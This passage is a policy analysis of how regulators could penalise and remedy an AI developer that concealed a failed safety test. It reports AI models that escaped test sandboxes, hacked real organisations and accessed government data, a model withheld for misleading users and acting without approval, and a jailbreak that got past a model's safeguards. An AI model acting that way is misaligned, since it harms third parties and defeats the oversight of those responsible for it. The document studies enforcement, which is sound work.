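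Company A is less exposed to this problem, but even with a high turnover it may be unable to pay 2.5 billion if it has borrowed heavily to buy chips. When a company cannot pay, the law needs to influence someone else, such as the officer whom New York's proposed certificate would name on the company's filings. Audits before release also help, because they do not depend on the company having money left afterwards.

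### What a confession should cost

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to reward confession without weakening deterrence. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of p × F, the probability of being caught times the fine. If the authority fines companies that confess slightly less than that, they will prefer to confess. The penalty a company expects when deciding whether to break the law hardly changes, so breaking it becomes no more attractive. The authority also saves the cost of finding the breach.

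Company A's expected fine is 20 per cent of 600 million, or 120 million, so confessing pays if it costs less than that. A reduced fine for confessing does not solve the problem of the low maximum, because a company that gained 500 million and paid 120 million would still keep 380 million. With a maximum of 2.5 billion, the expected fine would be 500 million, and the Commission could charge up to that amount for a confession, which would recover the whole gain.

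The price should also depend on when the company confesses. By November 2026 the employee had come forward, and Company A's chance of having to pay the fine might have been 80 per cent, so it would have paid up to 480 million to settle. The Commission should offer the 120 million price only to a company that confesses before anyone suspects it. If the same price were available after an employee's report, companies would wait to see whether anyone talked.

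A company may stay silent even if the Commission would waive the whole fine, because disclosure can expose it to other liabilities. Suppose disclosure would cost Company A another 200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected cost from staying silent is 20 per cent of 800 million, or 160 million, while confessing would cost it 200 million for certain, even with no fine. The Commission would have to pay the company 40 million to make confessing as cheap as silence.

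The Commission cannot solve this alone, because California's attorney general and private investors could use what a developer confesses to the Commission. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would solve part of the problem. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, documents that a developer created only to prepare a report could not be used against it in civil, criminal or administrative cases. The original test logs would not have that protection, so an enforcer who obtained them could still prove the case. Developers would have seven days to report after learning of an incident.

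The EU lets the first cartel member to confess escape fines, so members race to confess. A developer that hides a test result usually has no partner who might confess first, but its employees might reveal the result. The more likely they are to do so, the sooner its executives will want to confess.

### Anthropic's review and OpenAI's late notice

Two disclosures from 2026 show how this works when a company finds its own failures, though both concern accidents during testing rather than lies about the results.

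After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own past cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had done so and published them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

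A later search covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner built the tests involved in all four incidents. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, and Anthropic will let those employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension.

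An outside regulator would have struggled to find these incidents, because the first search found one for every 47,000 runs and only Anthropic held the records. But the review is hardly proof that companies will confess without pressure. OpenAI's announcement had just given every victim of a strange intrusion a reason to suspect an AI company, which raised the chance of discovery.

OpenAI was slower to report an incident in Australia. On 18 June one of its unreleased models accessed non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The company learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records.

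Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before contacting those affected. He conceded it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

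That last admission matters most for setting penalties. If p was close to zero, the expected cost of silence was too, so almost any fine for the disclosed breach would have given OpenAI a reason not to send the email. A fine only for late notice would have had the same weakness once the notice was late, because staying silent would have looked cheaper than confessing late.

Searching is expensive as well. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 processors, and had notified more than 100 organisations. That daily spending is twice the highest daily fine for one violation under the Schatz-Warner bill. Reporting duties can also discourage developers from searching. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a developer that never looks at its logs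 may never have to report one. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring developers to review their test logs regularly and punishing those that do not.

### Whether punishing disclosed failures reduces disclosure

Penalizing developers based on their own reports could discourage them from disclosing accidents that outsiders are unlikely to find. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that the company reported itself, and other developers will have noticed. Nobody has yet measured whether they disclose less as a result. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, but a company may support a reporting duty and still resist particular penalties.

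Under a long-standing compromise in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that promptly reported an escaped agent but not one that knowingly published a false safety result.

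The US Environmental Protection Agency goes further for companies that find violations through their own audits. If they report within 21 days of discovery, correct the problem and meet other conditions, the agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. It may still recover any money they saved by breaking the rules. Under a 21-day rule, OpenAI's notice about Medicare would have been late if the company learned of the breach before 20 August. It would have missed the seven-day deadline in the AI Incident Reporting Act if the company learned of the breach at any time in August.

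Penalties should therefore depend on what the company did after it learned of the failure. A company that promptly reports an accident should normally be ordered to fix the cause and repair the damage. One that reports late should be fined, but much less than one that stays silent. The company should still compensate anyone the failure had already injured, since early notice does not undo the injury. Company A has no claim to this leniency because it hid its failure.

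### What the employee should receive

Company A's employee took a serious risk with no promise of a reward. Informants get no share of a fine under the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive or SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill. That could leave out outside testers, who may be among the few people able to contradict a false report.

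US federal law can reward whistleblowers generously. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when its sanctions exceed $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement. Company A's employee could use these routes only if the company had also misled investors or obtained federal money through the false report.

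Some evidence suggests that rewards work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large American frauds. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where rewards under the False Claims Act are often available, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also shows why people stay silent. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

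Rewarding whistleblowers with a percentage of the fine works badly when the fine is small. At the SEC's rates, an employee whose report led to a $2 million penalty under SB 53 would receive between $200,000 and $600,000. That is perhaps less than a year's pay for a senior AI engineer, who may also lose valuable shares. For a European fine of 400 million, the same rates would give the employee between 40 million and 120 million, far more than most people would need to replace a lost career. A better scheme would guarantee a few years' pay and cap the total reward at perhaps 5 per cent of a large fine, or 20 million in the European example.

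The payment should also be smaller if the employee waits to come forward without a good reason, as it can be under the SEC's rules. Otherwise an engineer who learned of the false result in February 2026 could earn more by letting the company repeat it to the Commission in September. Fear of retaliation and time spent trying to get the company to correct its report would both be good reasons for delay.

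## Deciding what to do about a model already in use

Even the maximum fine would leave Company A's model running. Customers have used it since February 2026, and the danger staff found in the failed test may still be there. The enforcer therefore has to decide separately what to do about the model.

The Commission's power to demand changes to a model took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Such a demand governs the company's future conduct, so it can cover a model released earlier, and the timing problems of the gap year do not affect this decision. EU law also requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that will work, which is a good rule for any enforcer.

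### Corrections, safeguards and withdrawal

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* reproduces the official text of the Commission's main powers over a released model. The Commission may request a developer to:

- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU;
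- (c) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The mildest remedy is a corrected report. Under point (a), the Commission can make Company A correct its technical documentation and the information it gives to companies building on the model. Point (a) does not mention Article 52 or Article 55, so the company could object if the Commission used it to demand the missing notice or better safety work. The Act does not require the public report. California is better placed to have the report corrected, because a judge can order a correction under the Unfair Competition Law.

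Publishing a correction is a small burden for Company A, but it also lets criminals learn which model failed a hacking test. The company should therefore add safeguards before it publishes the details, even if that delays the full correction by a few days.

New testing comes next, partly because the Commission has to test the model before it can demand a particular safeguard under point (b). Company A's internal failure is strong evidence of danger, but it is not an evaluation by the Commission.

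Safeguards can reduce the danger while most customers keep using the model. Company A could block hacking requests, limit the tools the model can use or watch for suspicious accounts. Carmakers already repair some products while they stay in use. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla sent out a software update and every car stayed on the road (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

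Point (c) covers the stronger measures and does not depend on an evaluation, although the measure must still be "necessary and appropriate". A restriction might limit the model to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. As the Act defines the terms for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting the product back or disabling it for those who already have it. For a model that runs only on Company A's servers, shutting off access does both.

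The Commission can fine a developer that refuses one of these requests, but it cannot itself switch off the servers, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep the model running for a while.

A developer of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Company A could try to use such commitments to gain immunity for its past conduct. If the Commission accepts them, it should state in its decision that they settle only the continuing risk and that it can still fine Company A for the false answer it gave in September.

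### Acting before the investigation is complete

The European Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of its July 2026 procedural regulation, which lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient before the company has fully answered it. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

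The employee's documents would probably meet that standard if they include the failed result. Urgency is harder to show, because the model has been available for ten months. The Commission would need evidence of a present danger, such as recent attempts to misuse the model or a test in which it still helps an attacker.

Company A might argue that the power to order interim measures is invalid. Interim measures appear in the implementing regulation but not in Article 93, and EU law does not let an implementing regulation add essential rules to the law it implements. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it ask a company to restrict a model, and that the regulation only provides a faster procedure. The company might also point out that Article 101 penalises refusal of a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. The Commission would be safer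 making a parallel request under Article 93, so that it can fine the company for refusing.

Article 5(3) provides for interim measures only before formal proceedings begin. If an authority opens its case against Company A before considering the danger, it may lose this option.

Under Article 6(2), the Commission may reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the developer broke its binding commitments, or if the systemic risk changed significantly. Suppose Company A persuades the Commission in 2027 that a new filter has removed the danger, and the Commission closes the case. If an engineer then reveals that the company tested the filter only on easy requests, the Commission can reopen it. Without this rule, the company could argue that the matter was final.

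### What the FTC's deletion orders destroyed

A withdrawn model still exists on the developer's machines. A model deletion order requires the developer to destroy it. Article 93 does not mention deletion, and the best-known precedents for it are settlements with the FTC.

| Company | FTC's allegations | What it had to destroy | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts. | Those photos, face data taken without express consent, and models developed with users' photos or videos | A sworn statement within 90 days and reporting duties for 20 years |
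| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without properly informing parents or obtaining their consent. | Data for which parents had not given consent, and models developed with unlawfully collected data | A sworn statement within 90 days |
| Rite Aid (2024) | It used unreliable facial recognition to look for shoplifters in hundreds of stores. | Photos and videos from the system, and any data or models derived from them | A sworn statement within 45 days, confirmations from third parties and a yearly certificate from the chief executive |

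The FTC alleged that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop technology that it also sold to businesses. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He criticised earlier settlements that had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

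*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a 2026 position paper, gives an economic reason for Chopra's approach. The paper argues that if a company can delete the data after training but keep what the model learned from it, the company keeps most of the benefit of breaking the law. Deleting the data once someone notices then becomes a cheap alternative to paying for it.

WW and Kurbo also paid a $1.5 million penalty. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), their order covered models they had developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, so the companies had to delete a model even if most of its data was lawful.

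The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid also covered copies held by others. The retailer had 60 days to identify everyone, except government bodies, who had received the images or models derived from them. It had to tell these recipients to delete the material and demand written confirmation. Law360 points out that this could be expensive for a supplier that had trained its own product on the images.

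These orders are weak precedents for deleting a popular model, because neither the Everalbum order nor the Rite Aid order required millions of customers to give up a product they used every day. Everalbum had closed its app in August 2020, and its successor, Paravision, said that its latest model used none of the app's data, according to JD Supra. If so, the order destroyed technology that the company had already replaced. The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition between 2012 and 2020, years before the order.

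A sworn statement that a model has been deleted is also hard to check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. Inspectors can watch a company erase its servers, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. They have to rely mostly on the threat of prosecution for perjury and the chance that an employee will report a hidden copy.

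The larger difficulty is that Company A broke the law in a different way from Everalbum, which could not have lawfully developed its models without its users' consent. Company A could have lawfully trained the same model by sending the Commission a notice. Its lie let it sell the model months too early, so the fruits of its deception are the early sales more than the weights. Chopra's reasoning therefore supports taking the profits from those sales, and would support deleting the model only if Company A could never have lawfully released it.

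The testing requirements in the Rite Aid order fit Company A better. The FTC had accused the retailer of using facial recognition without first testing its accuracy. The order banned the technology in Rite Aid's stores for five years and set conditions for any later surveillance system that uses biometric data. Rite Aid must test such a system before deployment and at least once a year afterward, under conditions close to real use, and may deploy it only with reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. An enforcer could similarly bar Company A from offering its model for sensitive tasks until independent tests show that the danger is under control.

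### Taking back the profits

Disgorgement of profits removes the reward for lying without taking the model away from its users. The leading American case is *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife, Xin Wang, raised almost $27 million from foreign investors to build a cancer treatment centre in California, but spent most of it on marketing and salaries and sent some to their own accounts. A court ordered them to repay everything they had raised except the money left in the project's accounts. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement must not exceed a wrongdoer's net profits, so courts have to deduct legitimate business expenses. It also held that the money should normally go to the victims.

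If Company A had needed three months to fix the danger, the relevant profits are those it made in the three months when the model should not have been on sale. Suppose it earned 900 million from the model in that time and spent 400 million on serving customers:

900 million − 400 million = 500 million

The company would probably also try to deduct the $280 million it spent on computing for the training run. A court should allow at most part of it, because the model kept earning money long after those three months. Company A would also argue that some customers would have paid the same price had they known the truth. Internal sales forecasts and customer contracts could help settle that.

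In *Liu*, the Supreme Court interpreted the SEC's powers under securities law, so the ruling would apply directly only if Company A had misled investors. The gain would then come from selling securities at an inflated price, not from selling access to the model. The FTC is in a weaker position because the Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not recover money under its main power to seek injunctions.

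California's attorney general can also seek a defendant's profits, and the state is doing so against OpenAI. A statute gave the attorney general that remedy after the state's Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that private plaintiffs could not recover a defendant's profits under the Unfair Competition Law unless they had an ownership interest in the money. The AI Act has no separate order to surrender profits, so the Commission can take the gain into account only when it sets a fine.

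### Ordering a halt to further development

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would affect models OpenAI had not yet built. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to stop the company from:

- developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval;
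- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 in Florida without written notice;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy, or failing to warn of its faults;
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it does not have;
- letting ChatGPT encourage users to prolong conversations.

Uthmeier used OpenAI's own warnings as evidence. His motion quoted Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term (Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*). Uthmeier also argued that OpenAI's leaders had in effect endorsed an injunction by calling for the industry to slow down (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

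That overstates what they had agreed to. A company can want a rule for the whole industry and still object to an order that stops only its own work. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that safety policies should cover the entire industry. TechCentral.ie reports that the company had already paused the training of its most capable models and that it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model sometimes misled users or acted without approval. But OpenAI could end that pause whenever it chose, while an injunction would last until a court lifted it.

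Some of the requests fit the lawsuit better than others. Florida accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, which directly supports an order to stop misleading them. An order to stop training every new model needs separate evidence that the training itself endangers people in Florida. Tom's Hardware also notes that the consumer law behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", which would do little to stop training on computers outside Florida.

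An older case shows why a halt should be narrow. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Perez adds that the department issued a second suspension with the same effect, and that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and permits for new wells fell sharply. If a court were asked to stop all of Company A's training, it would raise the same objection, because the failed test concerned only one model.

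A narrower order could let Company A keep training but bar it from releasing its next large model until an independent tester confirmed the dangerous-capability results. If the company had also lost control of models during training, as OpenAI did, an enforcer would have a much better reason to stop the training.

### What an order can undo

| What Company A's conduct produced | What an order can achieve | What remains |
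|---|---|---|
| Weights held privately | The company can erase them and swear that it kept no copies. | A hidden copy could survive. |
| Models served online | The company can disable a feature or the whole model within minutes. | Users keep any answers and software they have saved. |
| Open weights | The company can remove its download page and ask other websites to do the same. | Everyone who downloaded the model still has it. |
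| Models made by distillation | The company can test its own smaller models and withdraw the dangerous ones. | Outsiders may have trained models on the outputs without telling anyone. |
| Products built on top | Customers can switch to another model if they have time and money. | They have to adapt and test their products again. |
| Knowledge gained | A court can restrict some uses of confidential records. | Staff remember which training methods worked. |
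| Market position | A court can take profits and release customers from their contracts. | The company keeps its reputation, its experience and many of its users. |
| Harm already done | The company can pay compensation and repair damaged systems. | Nobody can restore a life or make a leaked secret confidential again. |

Deletion is less severe for Company A than it first appears, because its staff now know what works. The company could probably train a similar model in 116 days, perhaps less, for another $280 million in computing costs. Deletion would therefore cost it less than the $500 million it gained, while customers would lose the model immediately.

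Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse. Many open-source licences cannot be withdrawn once someone has received the software. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) also notes that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company that had released the weights of a model it was under orders to delete. When an enforcer first contacts a developer that has kept its weights private, it should therefore forbid the developer to publish them.

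Distillation causes similar problems on a smaller scale. A model that Company A distilled from the original may have learned the original's hacking skill, or it may have learned only to write emails. Testing each distilled model would be fairer than deleting all of them because of their origin.

### Why unlearning is not yet dependable

Unlearning is the removal of a capability from a trained model without harming its other abilities. It would be an attractive compromise for Company A because customers could keep using the model without the dangerous skill. Engineers typically train the model further on dangerous questions to make it give useless answers or to scramble its internal signals, while also training it on ordinary questions to preserve its other abilities.

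The model may have stopped showing the skill without losing it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* explains that the influence of training data spreads across a model's parameters, so engineers cannot simply find the relevant part and delete it. Hacking is especially hard to isolate because it depends on the same understanding of software as ordinary programming.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tried to recover abilities that had supposedly been removed from models. They used specially written prompts and also changed the models' internal signals and weights. They could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training. Training a large model takes many thousands of steps, so anyone with the weights and a little skill could reverse the remedy with little computation.

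Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning can fail without a deliberate attack. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), they stored the models' numbers less precisely, as developers often do to save memory. At full precision, models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge the researchers had tried to remove. That average rose to 83 per cent at four bits per number. An authority that approved the full-precision version of Company A's model might therefore find that the dangerous knowledge has returned in the compressed version that customers use.

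Keeping dangerous material out of training from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material on biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Company A could use this method for its next model, but not to fix the one already in use.

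Lee, Foote and colleagues tested a compromise in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They applied unlearning to a model, partly scrambled the weights of a copy, and then trained the copy to reproduce the treated model's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. If that ratio held for Company A, which nobody has shown, the repair would cost between $168 million and $224 million, so the company might prefer to train a new model.

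Unlearning can still help as an extra safeguard when a model stays on the developer's servers, because customers cannot freely change the weights. The developer would have to stop customers from training the model further, or test every version customers produce. An enforcer should not allow a dangerous model back into use solely because it has undergone unlearning, and should not treat unlearning as a recall of open weights.

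### Products that reached the market through false information

Regulators in other fields have had to decide whether a product should stay in use after they discovered a lie about it.

When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 but left the approval of the merger in place, because it had also relied on other factors and had considered what would happen if Facebook could match users.

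The fine was less than 1 per cent of the roughly $19 billion that Facebook paid for WhatsApp, so the company kept nearly everything it had gained. Still, the Commission had a good reason to let the approval stand if the truth would not have changed it. The same reasoning is less favourable to Company A. If its safety framework said that a failed test must stop a release, the model would have stayed off the market in February had the company told the truth.

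In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to about $10 billion to settle claims over roughly 475,000 American diesel cars. Owners would receive compensation and could either sell their cars back or wait for an approved repair. Volkswagen had to buy back or repair at least 85 per cent of the cars by mid-2019 or pay more into a fund for reducing pollution. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) remarks that authorities in the United States and the EU had not explicitly told the company to stop using its cheating software at once. This kept polluting cars on the road, but people who had bought them in good faith did not lose their transport overnight.

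An AI remedy could offer customers a choice like the one Volkswagen's customers received. Company A could offer its business customers either a refund or payment for their move to another model, and the enforcer could set a deadline for moving customers with sensitive uses. If the enforcer only ordered the model withdrawn, customers would have to cover the costs of the company's lie.

American medicines law goes further and directs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to withdraw approval of a drug if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so the FDA does not need to prove that the false statement made it dangerous. AI developers do not need such approval, so the Commission or a court has to find other grounds for withdrawing a model.

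In 2009 the FDA found that the drug maker Ranbaxy had falsified data at a factory in India, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from that factory. But it told patients to keep taking the company's medicines, because it had no evidence that those on sale were defective and stopping treatment could hurt them. For Company A, the equivalent would be to block new releases that depend on the company's own test results while independent testers examine the current model.

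### What users lose when a model disappears

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The export-control order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, though McCann counts 19 because general access returned on 1 July (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

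The shutdown took very little time. Willison (2026) had a program send Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model answered just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and was unavailable by 6:59, when users saw an error message with instructions to switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that controls its servers can withdraw a model quickly, and offering an older model can reduce the disruption for some customers.

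The episode also shows how a narrow legal order can have a broad effect when the company has no technical way to tell its users apart. An enforcer who wants to restrict Company A's model to vetted customers should first check whether the company can identify them. If it can't, it will have to withdraw the model entirely.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities. Users regained access only after Anthropic trained a new filter, which by the company's account blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic maintained that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, users lost access for more than two weeks to a model that added little danger.

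The Fable 5 case is still a poor test of how to remedy concealment. Nobody accused Anthropic of hiding a result, and customers had relied on the model for only three days, whereas Company A's customers have had ten months to build products on its model. The government also issued the order under national-security powers and published no specific finding that Anthropic could contest. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specified who coordinates a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume.

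A rough calculation helps to decide when users should bear the cost. Suppose withdrawing Company A's model would cost customers 10 million a day in lost work. A suspension of 19 days would cost them 190 million. If the feared attack would cause 1 billion in damage, the suspension is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 19 percentage points:

190 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.19

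If the model could help someone cause 100 billion in damage, reducing the probability of that damage by about 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify withdrawing the model. Blocking only the dangerous requests might cost customers 1 million a day, so a tenth of that reduction would justify it. These figures are invented, but they show why a model that can help with biological weapons may need to be withdrawn immediately, while one with moderate hacking skill needs only a filter.

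### Remedies for Company A

Suppose first that Company A kept its weights private and that the failed test measured hacking ability. The enforcer should begin by preserving the version that staff tested and its logs, and by forbidding the company to publish the weights. Deleting the model at this stage would destroy evidence that both sides need.

The Commission should then seek an immediate limit on the dangerous requests, through an interim measure and a matching request under Article 93. Company A can block those requests for most users and give vetted security teams access if it can verify them. Once the filter works, the company should correct its documentation, tell customers about the failed result and replace the public report.

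Independent testers could have 30 days to repeat the original test and try to get around the new safeguards. If the model passes, customers can keep using it under continued monitoring. If it fails and the company cannot quickly repair the safeguards, the Commission should have it withdrawn. Company A should pay for customers to move to another model. Low-risk customers could have up to 90 days to move if the company can isolate them from the dangerous functions, but access to those functions should end at once.

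California should seek as much of the 500 million in early profits as it can prove, and a court order requiring outside tests before Company A's next large release. A general halt to training would be excessive on these facts. Permanent deletion would also be excessive, unless the retest reveals a danger that no safeguard can contain and the company cannot be trusted to keep the weights secure. If the failed test measured help with biological weapons, the Commission should have the model withdrawn and let it return only after the independent tests.

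If Company A published the weights in February, withdrawing the model can achieve much less. The company should remove its own copies from public download pages, ask hosting services to do the same and warn known users about the failed result. Fewer new people would then find the model, though determined attackers would still have it. A patched version would help users who want a safer model, but anyone who prefers the original could keep using it. Company A should keep its own copy under tight security so researchers can study the danger.

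Money should then go towards protecting people the model could hurt. Volkswagen had to pay to reduce pollution because nobody could recover the gases its cars had already released. Company A could similarly pay to repair vulnerable software or, if the danger is biological, to help laboratories screen suspicious orders for genetic material. The Commission would also have a stronger reason to fine the company more than the 400 million suggested for a deliberate lie, because publishing the weights made the infringement more serious. Above all, the enforcer should stop the company from publishing the weights of its next large model until outsiders have checked the results.

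## Making the penalty hold against appeals, borders and politics

Company A will delay paying a fine. It can challenge the decision in court, keep its money out of the enforcer's reach, or wait for politicians to change the law. The enforcer can prepare for most of these tactics while writing the decision.

### From preliminary findings to a final fine in Europe

Once Company A receives the Commission's preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence before it responds. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, the company receives redacted copies of all the documents the findings mention. The unredacted file goes only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance. They may not pass the documents to the company, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's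 end.

Access to the file could expose the employee who came forward, since an internal email may reveal who leaked it even if it doesn't name them. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from the outside experts too, but it may then be unable to use that document. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot rely on an incriminating document it kept from the company. The Commission should therefore use the employee's report to decide which records to demand from Company A, and base its findings on those records.

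Company A's written defence can be at most 50 pages. That is short for a dispute over thousands of test transcripts, but the transcripts can go in an annex, which does not count towards the limit if it contains only evidence.

If the Commission imposes a fine, Company A has about two months to challenge it before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. As Freshfields notes, EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Increases are rare, but in 2007 they raised the chemical company BASF's fine for a feed additive cartel from €34.97 million to €35.02 million.

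A fine is easier to defend as fair when courts can review it thoroughly. In *Menarini*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a competition authority could impose a criminal-type fine itself, because Italian courts could re-examine the whole decision.

An appeal can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for using its market power to exclude a rival. In 2022 the General Court rejected part of the Commission's case and cancelled the entire fine, because it could not tell how much of it was for the part that survived. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for that part. To avoid the same problem, the Commission should set separate amounts for Company A's misleading answer and for its continuing safety breaches.

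Company A cannot delay payment simply by appealing, because companies that challenge a Commission fine usually have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Irish data protection fines, by contrast, become payable only after a court confirms them. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026).

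### What American agencies can still impose

American agencies have less freedom to impose fines themselves. The SEC accused George Jarkesy, who ran two investment funds, of misleading investors. It tried the case before its own administrative judge and fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit and the fine was meant to punish.

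The SEC can still seek the same penalty in federal court. *Jarkesy* also left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a federal agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. The Court reasoned in that earlier case that Congress had created a duty unknown to the common law. If Congress set up an AI regulator, a fine for failing to report a training run would have a fair chance of standing without a jury under *Atlas Roofing*. Reporting a false test result would look much more like fraud, so the regulator would probably need a jury to impose a fine for it.

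The Supreme Court approved another route in June 2026. By eight votes to one, it upheld the procedure that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had used to fine AT&T and Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC can find a company liable and calculate a penalty without a jury, but the company need not pay until the government sues and wins at a new jury trial, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the two companies had paid believing they had to.

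Congress could give an AI regulator the same power. The regulator's findings would embarrass a developer immediately, and the developer might settle as a result. But it could also refuse to pay, and the government would then have to prove its whole case again.

These rulings do not affect California's case, because the constitutional right to a civil jury applies only in federal courts. California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that a judge decides claims for civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. The court has not ruled on penalties under SB 53.

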